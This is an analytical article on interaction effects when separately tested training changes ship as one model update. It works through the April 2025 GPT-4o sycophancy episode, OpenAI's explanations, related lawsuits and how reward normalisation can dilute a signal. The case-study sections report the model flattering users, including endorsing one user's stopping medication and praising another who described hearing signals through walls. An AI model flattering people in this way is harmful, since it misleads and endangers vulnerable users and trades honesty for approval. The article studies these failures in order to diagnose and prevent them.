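# Interaction effects when individually beneficial model changes are shipped together

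## What a bundled model update is and when changes interact

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company initially assessed that together they may have caused this behaviour.

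Researchers call the behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests. OpenAI put the update together in an ordinary way. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it says its staff often test many minor adjustments to training independently, combine them into a single model and then evaluate that model for launch. A *bundle* is a set of separately developed changes that go out as one update, and a *regression* is a behaviour that is worse after an update than before it. Tests of the separate adjustments compare each one with the old model, but users only get the bundle. Whether the separate results hold for the bundle depends on how the changes combine.

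### How a developer assembles an update

Work on an update starts from a *pre-trained* model, a network that has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains this network on prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models. Next, in *reinforcement learning*, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more scoring procedures rate them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Each such score is a *reward signal*. According to OpenAI, its signals have to cover several things, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour at the end of training, so adding a signal reduces every existing signal's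 share of influence, even if nobody has changed those signals.

Some of these aims conflict from the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection trained a model on automatic checks, on rubrics applied by a judge model, and on reward models calibrated to human judgements. Its developers found that the principles they wanted to teach often conflicted. Safety can conflict with following instructions, and making a model more helpful can make it less accurate. They trained one model for coding and other multi-step tasks and a second for these principles, then merged the two by training a final model with guidance from both. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of merger with twelve specialist models.

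Developers can also merge changes directly in the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, trained separate specialists for instruction following, calling external software functions and general conversation, then interpolated between their weights. The result depended on the order of merging. With the same three specialists and identical merging coefficients, the average score on an English function-calling test was 72.2 when the general specialist came last and 67.8 when the function-calling specialist did. A full description of a bundled update therefore has to include how the changes are combined as well as what they are.

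Other changes do not alter the weights. *Memory* lets a chatbot draw on what the user told it in earlier conversations. The *system prompt* is text the developer places before the user's messages, with instructions on tone, length or the use of tools. Editing the system prompt can be a substantial change by itself. OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026) record an update to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, made in January 2026 through the system prompt. System prompt changes are also much easier to test separately, because a developer can remove a line and rerun a test the same day, whereas removing a reward signal means training the model again without it.

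Developers test the candidate in several ways before release. An *offline evaluation* runs it on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and scores the responses. Expert staff also talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares results such as thumbs-up rates or product usage. Developers can apply any of these tests to a single change or to the finished bundle. Either way, a test detects only the behaviours that its prompts elicit and its scores measure.

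### The interaction between two changes

Suppose change A is a new reward signal and change B an edit to the system prompt. Four models are then possible. Let Y stand for some measurement of each, and let two digits show which changes are present, A first: Y00 is the old model's result, Y10 the result with A only, Y01 with B only, and Y11 with both. The *effect alone* of A is Y10 − Y00, and that of B is Y01 − Y00. The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of the two together differs from the sum of their effects alone:

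I = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) uses the same expression for medical trials in which patients receive one of two treatments, both or neither. It can also be written as I = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00), which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. If I is zero, A has the same effect with or without B. For a bundle of three or more changes, the same kind of comparison subtracts the effects of the individual changes alone from the bundle's total effect.

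The table gives invented scores on a test of answer quality, where higher is better. The two cases differ only in the bundle's score.

| Model | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (Y00) | 70 | 70 |
| A only (Y10) | 72 | 72 |
| B only (Y01) | 73 | 73 |
| A and B (Y11) | 74 | 68 |
| Prediction from adding the effects alone | 75 | 75 |
| Interaction I | −1 | −7 |

In case 1, change A adds 2 points alone but only 1 point once B is in place, so its benefit shrinks but both changes are still worth having. In case 2, A adds 2 points alone but subtracts 5 once B is in place, so the sign of its effect reverses. Statisticians call the effect of one change, averaged over the states of the others, its *main effect*. For A this is +1.5 in case 1 and −1.5 in case 2, although its effect alone is +2 in both. A team that tests each change only against the old model has measured effects alone, not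 main effects.

Interactions that alter the size of a gain are easy to find in model building. *Compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that multiplying the separate gains of several improvements to small models predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the actual gain was 7.9 times. Every improvement could still be worth including despite the overestimate. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested combinations of five changes to small language models and found milder effects. The largest gains mostly combined, though some smaller interactions appeared again on repetition. That study uses "interaction" only for cases where one change alters how well another works, and treats redundancy, where two changes supply the same benefit,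 as a separate matter. The formula above counts both, since the second of two redundant changes adds less than it did alone.

A likely reversal occurred when Tsymboi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two reward signals at once, one for instruction following and one for function calling. Instruction following improved from 0.731 to 0.801, but function calling in English fell from 61.2 before this training to 54.5, even though one of the signals rewarded that skill. On a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the function-calling signal alone had raised the corresponding score from 68.6 to 72.3, and the instruction-following signal alone had left it almost unchanged. The pattern looks like case 2, but these results don't measure I because the single-signal and two-signal results come from models of different sizes, and neither model has all four scores needed.

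If A and B each raise a score alone but the bundle scores below the old model, then B's effect must reverse when A is present. The bundle's score (Y11) is below the old model's (Y00), which is below the score with A alone (Y10), so adding B to a model that already has A lowers the score. The same reasoning applies to larger bundles. If the changes are added one at a time, the score rises at the first step but ends below where it started, so at least one change that helped the old model must lower the score when added after others. This holds only if each change really improved the measure on which the bundle got worse. Release tests usually require less. They check only that a change keeps some harm under a limit, or that no harm is detected, and a change can pass either check while making the model slightly worse.

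### Three explanations for a failed bundle

A bundle can regress even when every change passed testing on its own and the changes don't interact. This can happen through *accumulation*, where small harms add up past a limit, or through *unmeasured harm*, where one or more changes cause a harm that none of the tests in use could detect.

Suppose a developer tolerates flattery in at most 5% of responses, and its old model flatters in 2%. It bundles three changes, each of which alone might raise the share by 1.2 percentage points, to 3.2%. Under accumulation, these increases add up to 3.6 points, so the bundle reaches 5.6% and fails. Removing any one change brings the share down to 4.4%, so the developer could ship any two of them, and no single change is to blame. Accumulation is also easy to miss because a test too small to detect a one-point increase will pass any number of changes of that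 size when they are tested separately.

Now suppose the changes still give 3.2% each alone, but the bundle reaches 9%. The parts account for 5.6%, so the interaction adds 3.4 points. If all of that excess comes from combining A and B, removing the third change, C, lowers the share only to 7.8%, while removing either A or B lowers it to 4.4%. An *ablation* removes one component and measures what changes. With two changes, it measures the effect of one in the presence of the other, so the result differs from that change's effect alone by I. A match between the two figures therefore suggests accumulation, while a difference larger than sampling error and run-to-run variation suggests an interaction.

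The developer's offline evaluation can also miss a harm. It might consist of factual questions, which rarely prompt flattery, and find flattery in 2% of responses from every version, including the bundle. Users who discuss their business plans or quarrels then get flattery in 9% of responses. The developer can find the source by building a test from conversations like those and running it on the old model, each single-change version and the bundle. If A alone already scores 9%, the harm came from A from the beginning, not from addition or interaction, and A's passing result was wrong.

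Unmeasured harm can coexist with either of the others, since a missing test can hide one bad change, a sum of small harms, or an interaction. Two questions need separate answers, in order. The first is whether the tests in use could detect the harm. The second is whether, on a test that can detect it, the effects of the separate changes add up to the effect of the bundle. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, so the favourable results for the separate changes are weak evidence that each was harmless in that respect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similarly ambiguous case. An instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of testing, but the company says it damaged coding "in combination with other prompt changes", and one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

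Running the same adequate test on all the relevant versions settles whether the changes interact. Developers who keep the single-change versions after testing can collect these results within days of a complaint. Teams that haven't kept them must train them again or remove changes from the bundle and retest it (ablation).

### Why the answer depends on the scale

The formula for I subtracts measurements, so it needs a scale on which equal differences mean equal effects. Percentages, the obvious choice for a behaviour such as flattery, can mislead. A change that raises one behaviour from 2% to 4.8% may have as strong an effect as a change that raises another from 50% to 71%.

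The usual alternative is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 2% has log-odds of −3.89. Equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in probability. In an example from Breheny's regression course, adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 90% only to 96%.

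Suppose that a model flatters users in 2% of its responses, and that each of three changes adds 0.9 to the log-odds of flattery, regardless of what else is in the model. Each change alone raises the rate to 4.8%, which stays under a limit of 5%.

| Changes present | Log-odds | Share of responses that flatter | Prediction from adding percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.89 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Any one | −2.99 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
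| Any two | −2.09 | 11.0% | 7.6% |
| All three | −1.19 | 23.3% | 10.3% |

Adding the three increases in percentage points predicts that the bundle will flatter in about 10.3% of responses, but it does so in 23.3%. The interaction is therefore 13 percentage points, more than half of the final figure. On the log-odds scale there is no interaction, because each change adds 0.9 and the bundle adds 2.7. An increase of 0.9 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.46, and each multiplication starts from a larger base, so the same change adds 2.8 percentage points when it comes first, 6.2 when it comes second and 12.3 when it comes third.

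Interaction can also be measured on a third scale, the ratio of probabilities. In the example, each change multiplies the share of flattering responses by 2.39. If the three effects multiplied, the share would be 27.3%, but the bundle's share is lower. The same results therefore show a harmful interaction in percentage points, none in log-odds and a mildly protective one in ratios. Walter and Belo define interaction on differences in probability, ratios of probabilities and ratios of odds, and point out that its absence on one scale implies its presence on another.

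Loftus (1978) described this problem in psychology in *On interpretation of interactions*, using an invented memory experiment in which one group appeared to forget faster than another, judging by the proportion of correct answers. He drew four curves that could relate this proportion to the quality of the stored information. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it. The conclusion therefore depended on which curve was correct, which nobody had measured. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) make the same point in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a 100 km car journey. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time.

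Interactions of this sort are called *removable* because some order-preserving rescaling of the outcome makes them vanish. A reversal of sign is not removable. If A raises a score without B and lowers it with B, no order-preserving rescaling can turn the drop into a rise, so case 2 in the earlier table is an interaction on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, regard reversals as relatively rare and usually of considerable interest when they occur. They also warn against accepting only reversals as evidence of interaction, because that would miss important differences in size.

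Their review contains a medical case with the same structure as the flattery example. In a study of lung cancer, smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos exposure by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below the 221 predicted by multiplying the two effects and slightly above the 30.9 predicted by adding them, though chance could explain the latter difference. The data could not establish which scale reflects the biology. The investigators were asking the narrower question of whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking, which depended on the number of extra cancers.

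The 5% limit applies to the share of responses that flatter, so the developer has to judge the bundle for release in percentages, and 23.3% fails even if the effects add exactly in log-odds. Log-odds may be the better guide for forecasting a bundle before anybody has trained it. Going from 2% to the 5% limit is an increase of 0.95 in log-odds. If three equal changes add on this scale, the bundle stays within the limit only if each change alone keeps the rate at or below about 2.7%, which is a much stricter requirement than 5%. In the example, adding the percentages would have predicted a rate of 10.3%, which is over the limit but less than half the true rate. Checking each change separately against the limit would have missed the failure.

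Some evidence that language models behave this way comes from interventions that don't change the weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, pushed a small model toward particular personas by placing example answers in its prompt while also adding a vector to its internal activations. The two effects added in log-odds, and a formula based on that assumption predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. As a result, behaviour can change little over a wide range of settings and then shift abruptly. The relation broke down when the added vector was too large, and it may not extend unchanged to reward signals or training data.

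For reinforcement learning, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an equation that suggests a further complication. If π is the share of responses showing a behaviour and L its log-odds, then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where g is the advantage that the reward gives the behaviour and κη is a constant of the training recipe. The developers used it to predict whether training would amplify or suppress particular misbehaviours. The last factor makes a rare behaviour slow to move: at 11% the same advantage shifts log-odds about five times as fast as at 2%. Two signals that both favour flattery, and whose advantages add, would carry the behaviour out of the slow region sooner than either could alone. Below 50%, their joint effect would then exceed the sum of their separate effects even in log-odds, and a forecast of 23.3% for the three changes above would be too low.

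## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has not published measurements of this kind for the GPT-4o update. The available evidence consists of two posts by the company, remarks by its staff, press interviews and, since late 2025, court filings. These sources largely agree on what happened that April but do not all give the same cause.

### How OpenAI chose the version it released

The most detailed account of the choice is the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They were also working on the chatbot's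 memory. OpenAI kept the handful of versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some of its users.

Staff called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

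HH still had to go through a "vibe check", OpenAI's term for hands-on testing by expert staff. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran it. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

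OpenAI describes these doubts more mildly. In its post-mortem of 2 May, it wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. If the employees' account is right, part of the company had identified the problem by name before release and lacked only a measurement of it, whereas in OpenAI's account the testers had noticed a symptom without recognising what it was. In either case, the company gave a set of favourable results more weight than the judgement of a few people, which it has since called the wrong decision.

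Those results covered the combined model as well as its parts. Offline evaluations of HH, including behavioural ones, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to stop a release. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) estimates that a process like OpenAI's produces hundreds of signals about a model, and argues that so many measurements can make researchers think they have measured everything that matters.

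One weakness of the A/B test was that it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also trained the model to win. The update included a new reward signal made from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged versions in A/B tests by the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences between responses and how much people used the product. If users tend to approve of flattery, more flattery would have improved HH's score in the test. Picking the winner from several candidates could have made this worse. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered users, selecting the one that users liked best would tend to select one of the more flattering ones, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

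### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. LatestLY's *OpenAI Releases Improved GPT-4o With Memory Saving, Enhanced STEM Problem-Solving* reports that the company told users to expect changes to when the model saved memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and more proactive responses. OpenAI did not provide new benchmark scores because, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), such improvements are difficult to quantify.

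Users began complaining immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several more dangerous responses that users reported, including one endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user wrote that they had stopped their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and the model replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

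OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided to withdraw HH. Replacing a model takes time, so late that night the company edited the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison (2025) published both versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and try to match their "vibe". The new one told it to be warm and honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

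OpenAI confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, according to a correction Willison later added, which also noted that other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The phrase had briefly looked like the explanation. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written that the company launched the model with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had found an "antidote". OpenAI says the edit to the prompt mitigated much of the harm, but this does not show that the old prompt was at fault, because a new instruction can suppress a behaviour that came from somewhere else.

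The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems during the switch. On Tuesday afternoon, Fortune reported, Altman announced that all free users were back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. The rollback removed every change in HH together, so it didn't show which of them had caused the harm.

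### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and named one cause. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said something similar in a Reddit question-and-answer session. Georgetown Law quotes her as saying that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback.

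The post-mortem three days later named several. The update contained candidate improvements in the use of feedback, in memory and in the freshness of the data, "among others". OpenAI's "early assessment" was that, once combined, each of them "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy", although none had looked harmful alone. It was more confident about some parts of this than others:

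- It stated as a fact that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
- It believed that the changes had, "in aggregate", weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
- It said user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, which had likely amplified the shift.
- It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

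OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have contributed, describe the primary reward signal, or say how much weight the new one had received. Its phrase "in aggregate" does not specify how the changes combined. Each may have slightly reduced the primary signal's influence, and the losses added up. Alternatively, the changes may have interacted, with the feedback signal rewarding flattery strongly only because other changes had already weakened the signal that penalised it.

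It is also unclear how new the use of feedback was. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said the update had introduced an additional signal, but three days earlier it had described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as its normal practice. A Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, adds that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. The Journal's sources, people involved in the training, did not specify which updates. If earlier versions had also learned from users' preferences, the April update increased an existing pressure towards pleasing people rather than creating one.

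Lambert infers that, for the new signal, OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers more often train such networks on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. He thinks the new reward was probably too easy to *over-optimise*, meaning that GPT-4o could learn to raise its predicted rating without giving better answers. He also quotes John Schulman, a researcher who co-founded OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are collected this way. Lambert is an outsider working from the post-mortem, but his account fits OpenAI's remark that feedback can favour agreeable responses.

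### The single cause named by staff

On the Monday of the rollback, the teams that worked on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several teams examined the components of HH and found that "the culprit" was training that had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This account is closer to OpenAI's first explanation than to its second, in which memory, data and other changes may also have contributed.

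Both accounts can be true, since one change could have caused most of the harm while the others added to it or made it possible. The article does not describe how the teams reached their conclusion. They may have trained a version without the extra weight on liked exchanges, compared some of the candidates they had already made, or read through examples and recognised what users had been rewarding. Only the first is a proper ablation, and even that would not establish that the feedback signal was harmful alone. When two changes cause harm only in combination, removing either one eliminates the harm, so whichever change the team removes first will appear to be the cause.

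### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback restored a version from late March that staff called GG. When OpenAI released GG, it advertised better handling of detailed instructions and coding problems, improved intuition and creativity, and fewer emojis. Willison (2025) noted at the time that GG had taken second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of responses.

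GG was sycophantic too. While OpenAI was working on fixes, Altman wrote that the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that these updates included GG. OpenAI did not want to roll back past GG because it would have lost that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Journal also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

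Comparing a model with its previous version shows only what changed between them. If HH's evaluators used GG as their standard, they would have treated GG's level of flattery as normal, and a limit on the increase per update would have let the total keep rising. Each earlier update to GPT-4o could have added another small increase that passed evaluation.

A higher starting point can also make the next change look worse than it is, because the same shift in log-odds adds more percentage points to a rare behaviour after it has become somewhat more common. Earlier updates may therefore have caused part of the jump that users saw in April. Investigators who looked only at the changes combined in HH would miss that part, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate its size without sycophancy scores for the older versions.

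It is unclear when the drift began. In March 2025, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out only near the end of that month, so some of the emails may have been about earlier versions. In November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a litigation and advocacy group, and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If the plaintiffs can prove this, the model already tended to flatter users when it first came out in May 2024, before any of the updates discussed here.

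### What the lawsuits add

Later filings mostly concern OpenAI's motives. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed after a ChatGPT user's suicide, the plaintiff argues that OpenAI designed the model's memory, humanlike manner and flattery to keep people talking, and that the April update made the model more humanlike and flattering. However, the complaint quotes OpenAI's own post of 29 April to explain why GPT-4o became so supportive. Eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against the company in October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement.

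Lambert had already rejected this view of the April update. He called it an error in training and evaluation, and said that the people who shape model behaviour at the leading laboratories were not thinking about user retention at all. The Times reporting suggests that his account is incomplete, because the product team was measuring how often people came back, and HH's advantage on that measure counted in its favour. A company that chooses the version people return to most can end up with a flattering model without anyone intending it.

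Knowing whether OpenAI deliberately pursued engagement would not show whether the harm came from one change or from several that interacted, since either could happen deliberately or by accident. Better evidence may come from an investigation by 42 state attorneys general. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), they subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for its records on sycophancy, among other subjects. Those records could include tests of the separate changes. In July 2025 Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

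### Which explanation the record supports

The combined model, HH, passed the tests that OpenAI used, doing well in offline evaluations and winning its A/B test, although people often describe this case as one in which changes passed their tests separately and then failed together. OpenAI did test the assembled model, and more tests of the same kind, on more combinations, would probably have produced more good results.

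OpenAI directly admits that it had no release test for sycophancy, so unmeasured harm has by far the strongest support of the three explanations set out earlier. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's main conclusion from the episode was that it urgently needed such tests. Work on them was already under way, and they were clearly feasible, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. GG had also reached users, which suggests that the gap existed before HH. Although OpenAI's quantitative tests missed the harm, the Model Behavior team did notice that something was wrong and, by some accounts, knew what it was.

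This explains how HH got through but not why it was so sycophantic, for which the evidence is much weaker. The earlier argument that at least one change must have reversed its effect does not apply, because the benefits and the harm were on different measures. The separate changes and HH all looked good on OpenAI's usual tests. OpenAI has reported no sycophancy results for the separate changes, so any of them could have increased sycophancy on its own.

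There is some evidence for both accumulation and interaction. OpenAI's phrase about tipping the scales suggests that the effects of the changes added up, and GG's sycophancy suggests that they had been adding up over more than one update. OpenAI also believed that several changes weakened a signal that had restrained sycophancy, just as another signal began to favour agreeable answers, which sounds more like an interaction. But these are interpretations of a few sentences in an early assessment. Measuring the interaction between the feedback signal and the rest of the update would take four scores on the same sycophancy test: for GG, for GG with only the feedback signal added, for GG with everything else added, and for HH. None of these scores is public, and nobody has published an ablation.

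User feedback is the most likely main contributor, since it appears in both of OpenAI's explanations and in the one its staff gave to the Times. These accounts all come from inside OpenAI, so they are not independent, but no other change has comparable evidence against it. For memory, OpenAI had only cases in which it made existing sycophancy worse. It is still unknown whether the feedback signal could have caused the problem without the other changes. If it could, a sycophancy test of that change alone would have revealed the problem before OpenAI combined it with the others.

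## Checking whether reward signals weaken one another

OpenAI believed that the changes in its April 2025 update had together weakened the reward signal that was holding sycophancy in check. A new signal can weaken an old one by opposing it or by diluting it. It opposes the old signal if it rewards flattering replies, offsetting the old signal's penalties. It dilutes the old signal if the two share a limited amount of influence, so even a signal unrelated to flattery leaves less for the one that restrains it. A developer can detect opposition by scoring flattering and candid replies with the new signal alone. Dilution depends on how the training procedure combines the signals, so it appears only when all the signals are used together.

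### What happens when rewards are added up

Developers usually combine several signals in a weighted sum. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores that each signal gives to a response y to a prompt x, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, the total reward is

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Training on this total alone would push the model towards whatever scores highest, however strange, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, build on a known formula for the best possible result:

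π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π*(y | x) is its probability after ideal training. The function exp is the exponential, and β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward move the model further. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to one. It is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. If the only possible replies are a flattering one, f, and a candid one, c, then

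log-odds of f after training = log-odds of f before training + [r(f) − r(c)]/β

In a constructed example, the starting model is evenly split between a flattering reply and a candid one, so its log-odds of flattery are 0, and β is 0.5. A primary signal with weight 1 scores flattery 2 points below candour. Training on it alone gives log-odds of −2/0.5 = −4, or 1.8% flattery. The developer then considers two more signals, each with a weight of 0.5. A feedback signal scores flattery 1 point above candour, and an unrelated signal scores both replies the same.

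| Signals in training | Flattery with a plain sum | Flattery with weights rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Primary and feedback | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Primary and unrelated | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| All three | 4.7% | 18.2% |

In a plain sum, the unrelated signal has no effect because it cancels out of the score difference between the two replies. The feedback signal raises the log-odds of flattery by 1 with or without it. Each signal adds its weight times its own score difference, divided by β, to the log-odds, so the signals cannot interact on that scale. They can still interact in percentages, as the three changes did in the earlier flattery example.

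Rescaling keeps the total weight of the signals fixed at 1. Adding the unrelated signal brings the weights to 1.5 before rescaling, so the primary signal's weight falls to 0.67 and flattery's disadvantage shrinks from 2 points to 1.33. Flattery rises from 1.8% to 6.5%, a larger increase than the feedback signal caused in the plain sum. The added signal is neutral toward flattery, so a team that tested it for a tendency to reward flattery would have found none.

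Dividing every weight by 1.5 has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 0.75, which keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. The damage therefore depends on how the starting model behaves. In this example, the starting model flatters in half of its replies. If it flattered in 2% of them, the same neutral signal would raise the rate after training only from 0.04% to 0.14%. The developer could also undo the dilution by lowering β.

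Adding a neutral signal can therefore weaken a restraint, but only if the signals have to share something limited. Explicit rescaling has this effect, and so can a fixed number of training steps, a cap on how far the model may move, or a fixed number of training prompts that the developer has to divide between signals. The primary signal's share of the total weight falls in both columns of the table, but in the first column it restrains flattery less only when another signal rewards flattery.

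### How normalisation changes the weights

Some training algorithms build in a limit of this kind. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm judges each response against the rest of its group. The *advantage* A of a response with total reward r is

A = (r − mean of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

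The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the rewards in a group vary. Dividing by it keeps the advantages in a similar range on every prompt, but any new signal that varies between responses then shrinks the contribution of the existing signals.

Suppose the model writes four replies to one prompt, two candid and two flattering. One reply in each pair uses headings. The primary signal again scores the flattering replies 2 points lower than the candid ones. A new signal gives 2 points for headings, and both signals have a weight of 1.

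| Reply | Primary signal | Headings signal | Advantage from primary only | Advantage from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid, no headings | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Candid, headings | 0 | 2 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Flattering, no headings | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Flattering, headings | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

With the primary signal alone, candid replies have an average advantage 2 higher than flattering ones. Adding the headings signal reduces the gap to 1.41, even though the primary signal and its weight are unchanged, and the flattering reply with headings is no longer discouraged. If the headings signal gave 20 points instead of 2, the gap would be only 0.20. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this as a general bias in GRPO towards signals with high variance, and proposes reweighting each signal by its variance to correct it.

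GRPO can also lose information about which signals a response satisfied. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers groups of two responses scored by two pass-or-fail signals. If one response passes neither, the other gets the same advantage under GRPO whether it passes one or both. The paper's alternative method, also called GDPO, normalises each signal separately within the group and takes a weighted sum of the results. It then normalises these sums across the training batch so that they do not grow as the developer adds signals.

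GDPO makes a signal's influence independent of its scale. In the four-reply example, assuming the other prompts in the batch look similar, the gap is 1.41 whether headings earn 2 points or 20. The gap is still less than 2 because the last step of GDPO makes the signals share a fixed total. GDPO can also enlarge a trivial difference. A signal that gave 0.02 points for headings would hardly affect training under GRPO, but GDPO would give it as much influence as the primary signal.

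Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call external tools from a correctness signal and a format signal. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. Other comparisons also give GDPO a modest advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write database queries and reports 67.3% accuracy with GDPO and 65.4% with GRPO, with standard deviations between runs of 1.7 and 1.2 points. However, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few processors, titles its chapter on GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

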